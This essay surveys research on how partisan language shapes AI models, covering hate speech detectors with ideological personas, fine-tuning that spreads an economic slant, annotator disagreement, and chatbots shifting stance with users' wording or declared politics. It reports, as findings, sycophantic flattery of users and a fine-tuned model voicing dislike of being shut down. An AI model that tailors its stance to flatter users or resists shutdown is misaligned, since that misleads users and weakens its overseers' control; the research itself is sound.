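Accuracy can also stay the same when a detector starts to use a word differently. Suppose that 50 of 100 posts are hateful. One detector flags 40 of them and nothing else. Another flags all 50, plus ten harmless posts. Both are 90% accurate, but the first labels 40 posts "hateful" and the second labels 60.

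*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* reports both kinds of error. The study gave general models persona prompts instead of training models on partisan text. The personas came from 200,000 computer-written descriptions of people. Each model answered the Political Compass questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers kept the 100 personas with the most extreme answers in each corner of the compass, such as the libertarian left and the authoritarian right. The models then judged 10,000 posts from the hate speech collection that Feng and colleagues had used.

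The personas barely changed overall accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, was right 78.0% of the time without a persona and 78.3% with one. The balance of errors did change:

| Llama 3.1 70B | Libertarian left | Authoritarian right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.9% | 78.9% |
| Hateful posts caught | 83.5% | 73.8% |
| All posts flagged | 36.7% | 31.5% |

The first row alone does not show that one set of personas missed about a quarter of the hateful posts and the other about a sixth. But with Qwen2.5 32B, another model in the study, the authoritarian-left personas flagged the fewest posts of all, so left-wing personas do not always flag more.

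The researchers also measured how often two personas gave the same verdict. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Personas from the same corner agreed more than personas from different corners, especially about 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups:

| Model | General posts, same corner | General posts, different corners | Political posts, same corner | Political posts, different corners |
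|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.654 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.639 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.583 | 0.414 |

The same-corner figures provide a noise floor, which many comparisons of partisan text lack. The gap between the camps widens as the models get larger, so a more capable model may imitate a partisan more distinctly. But this trend is based on three models, one of which comes from a different developer.

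With the political posts, all of which the data set counts as hateful, the small Llama model flagged more when it had a left-wing persona, whichever side the post attacked. The large one tended to protect its persona's own side:

| Group attacked | Flagged by left-wing personas | Flagged by right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
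| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The small model's pattern could count as a difference in denotation, since "hateful" covers more posts for one side than for the other. The large model's pattern is harder to interpret that way. Few Republicans would define "hateful" so that it covers an insult to Republicans but not the same insult to Democrats. They are more likely to think the Democrats deserved it. Researchers could test this by swapping the party names in each post and asking again.

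The persona results show that a general model has already learned links between political identities and judgments about hate, and that these links can change its decisions while its accuracy stays the same. They don't show that a model trained on a party's text would learn the same links. A persona's verdicts are the model's prediction of how such a person would judge, and these personas were invented and chosen for being extreme. The models that Feng and colleagues trained, like CommunityLM's, were given no instruction about whom to imitate.

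Prompting a model to adopt a persona can also exaggerate the effect of training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* includes a non-political comparison using GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI, which another team had fine-tuned to say that it was conscious and tested for 20 related attitudes, such as a dislike of being shut down. The fine-tuned model expressed these attitudes 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 82.3% for the ordinary model when told to pretend to be conscious. On politics, the same paper found that a persona prompt changed a model's tone more than its underlying views. Personas can therefore overstate or understate the effect of training, so results obtained with them need checking on a model trained on the community's text.

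### When a slant spreads to other subjects

In the main experiments of *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short sets of slanted questions and answers about economics, then tested it on subjects such as criminal justice, the environment, health and history. The slant spread to the model's answers outside economics. A model could therefore judge cases differently without learning anything new about the words involved.

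A second copy of GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The shift is the difference between the average scores after and before fine-tuning:

shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model

The original model averaged 0.58, slightly left of the midpoint. A fine-tuned model that averages 0.69 has therefore shifted by +0.11. The results were:

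| Training text | Number of examples | Shift from left-leaning version | Shift from right-leaning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic economics | 200 | +0.168 | −0.186 |
| Business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 | −0.135 |
| Human resources advice | 50 | +0.152 | none made |
| Think-tank explainers | 92 left, 147 right | +0.11 | −0.07 |

The last row gives the comparison with openly ideological text, which the researchers took from published questions and answers by organisations such as the Heritage Foundation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left. This text moved the model less than a set of 62 answers did on matters such as whether a company should issue bonds or borrow from a bank.

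The comparison shows that text can have a political effect without looking political, but not that a hidden slant is stronger than an open one. People wrote the think-tank text, while a language model wrote the rest, perhaps in a more uniform style that is easier to learn from. The think tanks also covered different subjects, and the researchers trained only one model on each side's text.

How neutral the professional text looks depends on the reader. The human resources answers describe full-time office attendance as a burden on carers and disabled employees, and say that rules requiring it "tend to be about control and real estate". Many managers would notice that slant. The finance answers are a better example of text that readers would not question.

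The model's political starting point also matters. Economics answers written to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 to the right too, presumably because it began on the left. In a repeat of the experiment on the smaller Gemma 3, the left-leaning economics text moved the model left (+0.09) and the right-leaning text moved it right (−0.04). But the balanced text moved it further right (−0.06), so none of Gemma's move to the right can be attributed to the right-wing slant.

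A check on GPT-4.1 that used no model as a judge gave broadly the same result. The researchers gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared their answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. The original model scored 0.047 on a scale where positive numbers mean closer to Democrats. It scored 0.073 after training on the left-leaning economics text, 0.034 after the balanced text and 0.008 after the right-leaning text.

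This makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour to particular words. The instructions for writing the economics answers banned party names, politicians and partisan buzzwords, but the slant spread anyway. Removing "socialism" or "woke" from a community's text would therefore not stop a model from learning that community's politics. Two hate speech detectors could also disagree because one was trained on right-leaning articles about tax, although this is an inference, since the experiments mostly tested the models' opinions and preferences and did not have them classify posts.

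Training on partisan text can shift a model's outputs even when conservatives and liberals mean the same thing by a phrase, such as "turn right". The researchers asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork or stirring clockwise or anticlockwise. The original model chose the "right" option, counting clockwise and starboard, 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after training on the right-leaning economics text and fell to 42% after training on the left-leaning text.

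Mixing the economics examples with an equal number of ordinary requests about programming and everyday tasks halved the left-leaning shift and nearly eliminated the right-leaning one. The makers of a community language model usually don't add such a mixture, because they want the model to reflect the community's outlook.

### Is there a correct label?

Every accuracy figure for a detector assumes that the labels are right. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, asked Democrats, Republicans and independents whether they found 2,310 YouTube comments on news videos offensive. About 20 people judged each comment, including at least six from each group, and the majority within a group decided that group's label. Cohen's kappa between the groups' labels was:

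| | General comments | Comments on abortion | Comments on guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that there may be "practically no agreement among annotator groups" on sensitive subjects, so the labels treated as correct depend on which group does the labeling.

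For abortion, the table does look political, with independents agreeing more with Republicans. The gun results are harder to attribute to party, because all three groups' labels were practically unrelated. If party explained them, we might expect independents to agree at least a little with one side. A majority vote among six or seven people is unstable, and kappa can also be close to zero when nearly every comment gets the same label. Comparing two random panels of Democrats on the same comments would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

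People were also reporting whether a comment offended them. A Republican can be offended by a remark about gun owners and accept that it doesn't offend a Democrat, even if both understand "offensive" the same way. Some of the difference may lie in what people object to. Among the general comments containing a common four-letter obscenity, Republicans marked 94% as offensive and Democrats 88%. Ratings also varied with beliefs in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021). People who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, and people who thought hate speech more harmful rated them as more offensive.

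Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, found much more agreement when they described posts instead of showing real comments. They asked 3,357 Americans whether they would remove the described posts if they ran the platform. The posts varied at random in target, author and severity, which ranged from criticism through incivility and dehumanising language to incitement.

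Members of both parties were more likely to remove posts that attacked Black people or Jews than posts that attacked white people, and more likely to remove severe posts than mild ones. Neither party's decisions depended on whether the post's author was a Democrat or a Republican. The one clear difference in priorities was that only Democrats were more likely to remove posts against Palestinians than posts against white people. But Democrats were about 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove posts of almost every kind, and 25 points more likely when the language was dehumanising.

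This looks like a disagreement about how much speech to remove, and mostly not about which speech is worst. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* reports a similar gap for false headlines. The probability of wanting a headline removed was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans, and Republicans were much more likely to call the removal censorship. A left-wing persona that flags more posts may be reproducing this policy difference, even though it is asked only whether a post is hateful.

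The experiment by Solomon and colleagues gave people descriptions of posts, so it can't rule out a difference in meaning. Two people who would both remove "dehumanising" posts may disagree about which real posts are dehumanising. The YouTube study has the opposite problem, because it used real comments and left people to interpret them. A study could connect the two by showing people real posts and asking them to describe each one before judging it.

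### Several models or several labels

If there is no single correct label, one response is to combine detectors with different partisan leanings, as Feng and colleagues did. On the main hate speech collection, their separate detectors averaged 88.58% and the combination reached 90.21%. They attribute the improvement to the range of political perspectives. But combining models often improves accuracy simply because they make different mistakes, so the fair comparison would be with a combination of the same number of detectors, all built on text from one side.

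The combination also merges the detectors' outputs into one answer, so it doesn't show where they disagree. Feng and colleagues scored that answer against the same single set of labels. A system that kept the outputs separate could show that the left-leaning detectors classify a post as hateful and the right-leaning ones do not. That would be useful to a researcher or a human moderator if the detectors classify posts as people on each side would, which this experiment did not test.

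Collecting separate labels from each group is more direct, and the labels probably matter a great deal. Weerasooriya and colleagues ran nine existing detectors on three million YouTube comments. Eight of them started from the same version of BERT and were trained on different labelled examples. Agreement among the nine was poor, with an overall kappa between 0.22 and 0.27. The training sets differed in their posts as well as their labellers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of who did the labelling. Still, the differences of one or two points between the partisan detectors look modest by comparison.

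Labels for what a group finds offensive have to come from members of that group. Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked people to predict what the other groups would find offensive. Democrats' and independents' predictions about Republicans agreed fairly well with each other (0.49) but less well with what Republicans said (0.37 and 0.35). A team without Republicans could therefore agree on labels that misrepresent Republican opinion. The direction of outsiders' errors also varies by group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, and posts about Asians as less toxic.

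Labels from members of the relevant group can still hide disagreement within it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that automated moderation fails to capture a community's varied attitudes towards slurs its members have reclaimed. A single Republican label for each post would similarly hide disagreement among Republicans, as would a single Republican definition of "socialism". Recording the share of each group that calls a post hateful would preserve more of that disagreement.

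Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, studied decisions to remove posts or leave them up, using 16,221 Americans' judgments of 102,463 online comments. They simulated teams of 20 moderators with different mixes of people, had each team decide which comments to remove, and calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group those removals eliminated.

Each group was generally better protected when more of the moderators belonged to it. Moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when men made up 10% of the team, but by only 12% when men made up 90%. Teams that mirrored the US population still gave the least protection to Black users and to lesbian, gay and bisexual users. When five moderators voted on each comment, lesbian, gay and bisexual users remained less protected than other users until roughly 70% of the moderators were also lesbian, gay or bisexual.

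Chen and Lee did not compare the political parties, but the same arithmetic applies to any minority with its own standard. Collecting everyone's judgments does not protect a group that then loses most of the votes. Letting users choose their own filters would avoid some of these votes, but it would not satisfy people who object to other users seeing a post, or those who object to anyone hiding it.

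Collecting labels separately from each party does not show why the parties differ. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans call a post hateful, they may understand the word differently, interpret the post differently, or be thinking about whether it should be removed. To distinguish these explanations, raters could say first what the post claims or threatens, then whether it is hateful, and finally whether a platform should remove it. If the parties disagreed only on the last question, the platform would have to settle a dispute about free speech, and giving its detector a second definition of "hateful" would not help.

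## How general-purpose models handle partisan wording

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from text by people across the political spectrum, some of whom use "socialism" as an insult and others as the name of a political programme. A model trained on this text could end up with a single reading of the word, an average of the different readings, or several readings that it switches between depending on who seems to be speaking.

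Training a model to predict the next word should favour switching between partisan usages. Suppose that half of the training text comes from Democrats, who call tax-funded services "socialism" 10% of the time, and half from Republicans, who do so 50% of the time. The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. A model that always gives "socialism" its average probability, 30%, has an average penalty of 0.61. Partisan vocabulary in the surrounding text is one of the easiest clues to which party is speaking. A model that can identify the party from such clues, and predicts 10% or 50% accordingly, has an average penalty of 0.51.

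In CommunityLM's test, GPT-3 got 28 of the 30 items right when told which party to speak for, which fits this account. But companies also train chatbots to be helpful and often to be even-handed, and that training could strengthen or suppress this switching between parties.

### One question in two vocabularies

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) tests whether a user's choice of words changes the position a model takes. It uses pairs of questions that ask about the same policy in the vocabulary of opposite sides. In one pair, the first question asks whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second replaces these phrases with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". Other pairs contrast "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". The questions cover ten topics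 in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large and Qwen 3.6. They also tested three closed models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The developers of the closed models also offer more capable ones, which may behave differently.

Each model answered in two formats, by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement on a five-point scale and by writing up to 50 words. Three of the seven open-weight models (Gemma 3, Command A and Llama 4 Scout) also served as judges. They placed every model's written answers on the same scale, without being told which model had written them, and the researchers used the median of the three ratings. On a sample of 200 answers, this median correlated at 0.85 with human ratings. For every topic, one side counts as the "pro"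 side, such as support for aid to Ukraine, and higher scores are closer to it. The effect of wording is then

effect = average score with pro-side wording − average score with anti-side wording

If a model scores 4.2 when asked about the Ukrainian government and 3.4 when asked about the Kiev regime, the effect is 0.8 points. Across all ten models and both formats, the average effect was 0.74 points. Averaging the published results within each group of models gives:

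| | Seven open-weight models | Three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Contested terms, agree or disagree | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Contested terms, written answer | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Loaded premises, agree or disagree | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Loaded premises, written answer | 1.68 | 1.22 |

In both formats, every model's answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used. Random variation can't explain this, because it would move answers away from that side as often as towards it.

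Changing the terms sometimes reversed a model's position, moving its answer to the other side of the scale's midpoint. This happened in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed its position in 20.9% of the agree-or-disagree pairs, compared with at most 0.9% for each of the other two. Some reversals must be due to chance, because models also contradicted themselves when asked the same question again. For written answers, the open-weight models' reversal rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%, depending on which model scored them. The average shifts are therefore firmer evidence than the exact number of reversals.

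The paired questions also differ slightly in meaning. "Unprovoked invasion" makes a claim about who started the war, and a model can disagree with a statement because of how it describes things. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that contested terms can carry such presuppositions. In a written answer, a model can object to a word and still answer the question, which may be why the terms had a larger effect in the agree-or-disagree format for nine of the ten models. Immigration had the smallest average effect of any topic (0.28), while Gaza had the largest (1.10). The immigration pairs may be closer in meaning, since "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" refer to nearly the same people.

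### Loaded premises and declared politics

Loaded premises had an average effect of 1.14 points, but much of that figure comes from how the researchers asked the questions. The comparison therefore does not by itself show that assumptions influence models more than vocabulary does.

In the written format, one question was how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart was how immigration depresses wages and takes jobs. A model that does what the user asks will explain both claims, and the scoring will count this as changing sides. In the agree-or-disagree format, the two sides' statements were separate claims. The open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 with the pro-side claims and 2.47 with the anti-side claims. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues reversed the second figure (6 − 2.47 = 3.53) and subtracted it from the first to get the effect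 of 0.76. A model that consistently favours the pro side, but agrees more strongly than it disagrees, would get the same result without changing sides. The open-weight models did agree with the pro-side claims and disagree with the anti-side ones in about 71% of topic-country combinations.

The third treatment did not change the question but added a short biography of the user, such as a liberal Black man in his forties who finished secondary school. Changing "liberal" to "conservative" moved the answers by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6). Race, gender, age and education had little effect. Among the open-weight models, ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variation left after allowing for the other factors, and no other attribute accounted for more than 2%. So the models adjusted to users' stated politics and mostly did not infer politics from demographics. The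 analysis leaves out Gemini, which gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography questions and more often failed to answer when the user was conservative.

*LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, also describes models moving towards a user's declared ideology. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, instead used persona prompts, which give the model a character to imitate rather than describing the user. They gave seven open-weight models 200,000 invented personas and the Political Compass questionnaire. Adding a right-wing authoritarian label to the personas moved every model in the intended direction. A left-wing libertarian label moved the largest models as intended, but moved three of the four smallest to the right on economics. Even without labels, the personas' answers covered 14% to 35% of the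 compass for the smallest models and up to 49% for the largest. Larger models seem able to take a wider range of positions, which fits the content moderation study's finding of a wider gap between partisan personas in its largest model.

### Is following the user's words understanding or flattery?

Two people, Ann and Ben, might each ask a chatbot whether socialism has worked in Europe. Ann uses the word for any large tax-funded service, while Ben uses it only for government ownership of industry. A chatbot that recognised this could tell Ann about popular public health services and Ben about nationalised companies that lost money. Its answers would differ, but its view of public services and nationalised industry would be the same in both. People routinely adjust their answers in this way when they understand what someone means by a word.

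Because Ann dislikes public health services, a chatbot could also tell her that they have failed, while telling someone on the left that they have succeeded. Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. Human raters tend to reward agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can encourage it.

A chatbot that changes its stance from one user to another may be adapting to what each user means by a word, or it may be flattering them. One could test this by following each loaded question with a fully described case, such as whether the government should insure everyone and pay private hospitals. The chatbot's answers about that case should match if it was only adapting to meaning, but should also differ if it was flattering its users.

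For some of the pairs, such as "the Kiev regime" and "the Ukrainian government", a difference in denotation is not a plausible explanation because both phrases refer to the same people. Calling a government a "regime" also conveys that it is illegitimate, and a model might be responding to that. Or it might simply be predicting what usually comes next, since sentences about "the Kiev regime" in its training text are mostly followed by arguments against helping Ukraine.

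Flattery is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models that respond strongly to a user's declared politics don't always respond strongly to the user's words:

| Agree-or-disagree format | Effect of contested terms | Difference between a liberal and a conservative user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.51 | 1.48 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

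If a tendency to please the user explained both columns, Qwen should react to partisan terms at least as strongly as Command A does. However, the two columns come from different questions, so small differences between them mean little. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest comparing base models with the chatbots built from them. If base models followed the user's terms as closely as the chatbots do, the cause would be the training text rather than the later training to please people.

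These experiments support the view that a model switches positions to match the wording it is given, rather than holding a single fixed one. However, they measured stance, so they leave open whether reading "the Kiev regime" would also change which governments a model classifies as regimes.

### Does broad training text give each group equal weight?

A model can use a group's reading of a word only if it was trained on enough of that group's language. Developers of general-purpose models rarely publish their training text, but anyone with access to a model's probabilities can check how well it predicts what each party writes.

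The usual measure is perplexity. Take two invented three-word slogans, and suppose that a model gives their successive words these probabilities:

| | First word | Second word | Third word | Average bits per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 | 2² = 4 |
| Slogan B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | (2 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 3 | 2³ = 8 |

A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits, and so on. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. For a text t of L words, or pieces of words, the formula is

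PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t))

where P(t) is the probability that the model gives the whole text. The less expected the text, the higher its perplexity.

In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) computed this and related measures for five base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and for the chat version of each. They used party manifestos, debates in national parliaments and speeches in the European Parliament, which together cover 37 languages. In most of these languages, the models predicted some parties' texts significantly better than others'.

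The finding about which kinds of party the models predict worst comes from fewer languages, the ten that had enough manifesto text from all five main party families. For each language, Lerner and Yvon ranked the families by how many bits the model needed per character, giving 4 points to the most predictable family and 0 to the least. If the models predicted every family equally well across languages, each would average 2. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical-right parties between 0.4 and 0.8.

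Ranks don't show how large the differences are. In length-matched Portuguese parliamentary speeches, the largest Llama base model needed an average of 521 bits to encode a text from the Socialist Party and 592 bits, about 14% more, for one from the far-right party Chega.

In the European Parliament, the same model's perplexity did not rise steadily from left to right. It was 17.7 for the Socialists and Democrats, 17.8 for the centre-right and 21.7 for members outside any group, many of them on the far right. But it was also 21.0 for the Greens, and only 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group on the right. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the models favour the large traditional parties over smaller ones.

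This evidence makes it hard to maintain that broad training text represents every party's language equally, at least for formal political text. A model could still correctly interpret speeches it predicts badly, because a speech can be hard to predict simply when it names obscure villages or jumps between subjects. Poor prediction does have practical consequences, though. In the European Parliament data, parties with higher perplexity tended to get worse machine translations, but the size of this relationship is uncertain because there were only eight groups to compare.

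The imbalance can also run the other way for a single word. In CommunityLM's collections, about four times as many Republican tweets as Democratic ones contain "socialist", so a model trained on both would get about 80% of its examples of the word from Republicans. If it averaged the two parties' readings, the result would be mostly Republican, however well the model predicted each party's text overall.

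Chat training seems to change which phrases models write more than it changes whose text they predict well. Lerner and Yvon found that the base models' perplexities for the European groups correlated almost perfectly with those of their chat versions. For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) collected 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party in Congress and counted how often they appeared in thousands of policy recommendations and comments on politicians that models had written. All the chat models used wording closer to the Democrats' than the Republicans', and the base models leaned the same way but much less.

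Rozado notes that some of this lean may reflect how ordinary the phrases are. The Democratic list includes "health insurance" and "domestic violence", which anyone might write, while the Republican list includes "balanced budget" and "marine corps". Counting phrases also can't detect differences in how a shared word is understood.

### Can a general model explain each party's usage?

The Bridging Dictionary relies on a general-purpose model to identify and describe differences in usage. Users can request definitions online, and a printable edition summarises how each party uses 796 terms. Jiang and colleagues chose these terms with a program that looked for words and phrases that both parties used often enough, but with clearly different frequency or sentiment. An editor adjusted the thresholds by hand.

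This selection favours differences in opinion. If both parties used "integrity" equally often and with equal approval, the program would not select it, even if they meant different things by it. The dictionary's 796 entries are therefore not a count of words with two meanings.

GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries from the same small samples as the definitions. A sample of 50 tweets is 0.4% of the Republican tweets that contain "socialist". A usage found in 2% of a party's tweets would be missing from such a sample 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and a short summary could omit even a usage that appeared in several of the sampled tweets.

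GPT-3.5 also learned a meaning for "socialist" before it was given the tweets. Many tweets are too short to show what the writer means by a word, so the model has to infer the rest from the meaning it already learned. The researchers withheld the party's name, which guards against stereotypes of Republicans but not against the influence of this earlier meaning. One could measure that influence by replacing "socialist" in the tweets with an invented word. If GPT-3.5 still arrived at the same definition, the definition would have to come from the tweets.

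The online tool lets readers check a summary against the tweets it came from. The journalist the researchers interviewed relied on this feature, and the interview led them to plan closer links between the generated text and its sources.

### Consulting several community models

Instead of asking one model to represent everyone, a developer can let it consult models trained on different groups' text. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes such a system, in which a large general model works with six small community language models. The researchers made these by fine-tuning copies of Mistral 7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and Reddit posts, the same six collections that Feng and colleagues had put together for their work on hate speech detectors. Each small model comments on the user's question, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways:

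- It summarises all the comments in one answer.
- It picks the comment that best fits a group the user has named, and bases its answer on that.
- It answers once for each comment, and the system averages the answers, weighting each community by its share of the population.

Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 90% after reading a left-leaning comment and 30% after a right-leaning one. With equal weights, the third method gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. Averaging is sensible for predicting a survey result but would be a poor way to define "socialism", since the average of two definitions may be one that nobody uses.

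Consulting the small models increased the answers' coverage of relevant values by an average of 68.5%. ChatGPT's accuracy in predicting the most common survey answer among Americans with a given party affiliation rose from 45.7% to 54.0%, compared with 48.5% when it was only told to reflect diverse perspectives. Predictions of how people in different countries answer surveys also improved, most for the United States, the source of much of the small models' training text.

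The comparisons did not include six comments from copies of Mistral 7B with no community training. Six extra comments could help a model cover more values even if they had nothing to do with politics or community, so some of the first gain may have come from having more text to summarise.

The large model's final answers reflected only 51% of the small models' comments, and about a third of the sentences in those answers came from none of the comments. If a community model used "socialism" in its community's sense, the large model could drop that sense or translate it into its own usage, as GPT-3.5 might in the Bridging Dictionary. The tests in *Modular Pluralism* covered values, moral choices and survey answers, but not what a contested word applies to.

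### Chatbots built for one side

A few companies already offer chatbots to people on one side of politics. The right-wing social network Gab has a model called Arya, which it says was "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Donald Trump's network, Truth Social, has Truth Search.

According to the campaign group Blue Square Alliance, there is no public information about how Gab trained its AI, Arya. So we don't know whether Arya learned from conservatives' writing, as CommunityLM's Republican model did, or is a general model instructed to sound conservative.

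In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave chatbots two political quizzes. Arya got the most conservative result of the seven chatbots on the Political Compass and landed in the furthest-right category on a Pew Research Center quiz. The researchers asked each question three times, and Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of the questions.

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested Arya for the Washington Post with realistic questions and limited its replies to 30 words. Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

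Gab may have changed the model between the tests, or a quiz may bring out opinions that a short written answer does not. The results may also differ because Schaul reached the models through their developer interface and supplied his own instructions, while the Brookings researchers used chat windows. If Arya's conservatism comes mainly from instructions that Gab adds to its chat service, it could disappear when someone else's instructions replace them. Arya would then be closer to a model given a persona prompt than to a community language model.

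Truth Search has even less to do with training on partisan text. It runs on the answer engine of Perplexity, a company unrelated to the measure of the same name. In the Brookings test, it cited a handful of conservative outlets in every answer but still scored left of centre on both quizzes.

*The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) shows that fine-tuning on modest amounts of politically slanted text was enough to move the quiz answers of two experimental chatbots, RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT, to the intended sides. In a later count of congressional phrases, Rozado found that LeftWingGPT strongly favoured Democratic phrases, while RightWingGPT favoured Republican ones only slightly. A model can apparently learn a side's opinions without learning to talk much like that side's politicians. But since ordinary chatbots lean towards Democratic phrases, even a slight Republican lean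 may be a substantial change from where RightWingGPT started.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how any of these chatbots interprets a contested word. A researcher could test Arya simply by asking whether a tax-funded orchestra, a public fire brigade and a state-owned steelworks are socialist, once in Gab's chat window and once through the developer interface without Gab's instructions. If the answers differed, Arya's interpretation of "socialist" would depend on Gab's instructions as well as on the model's training text.
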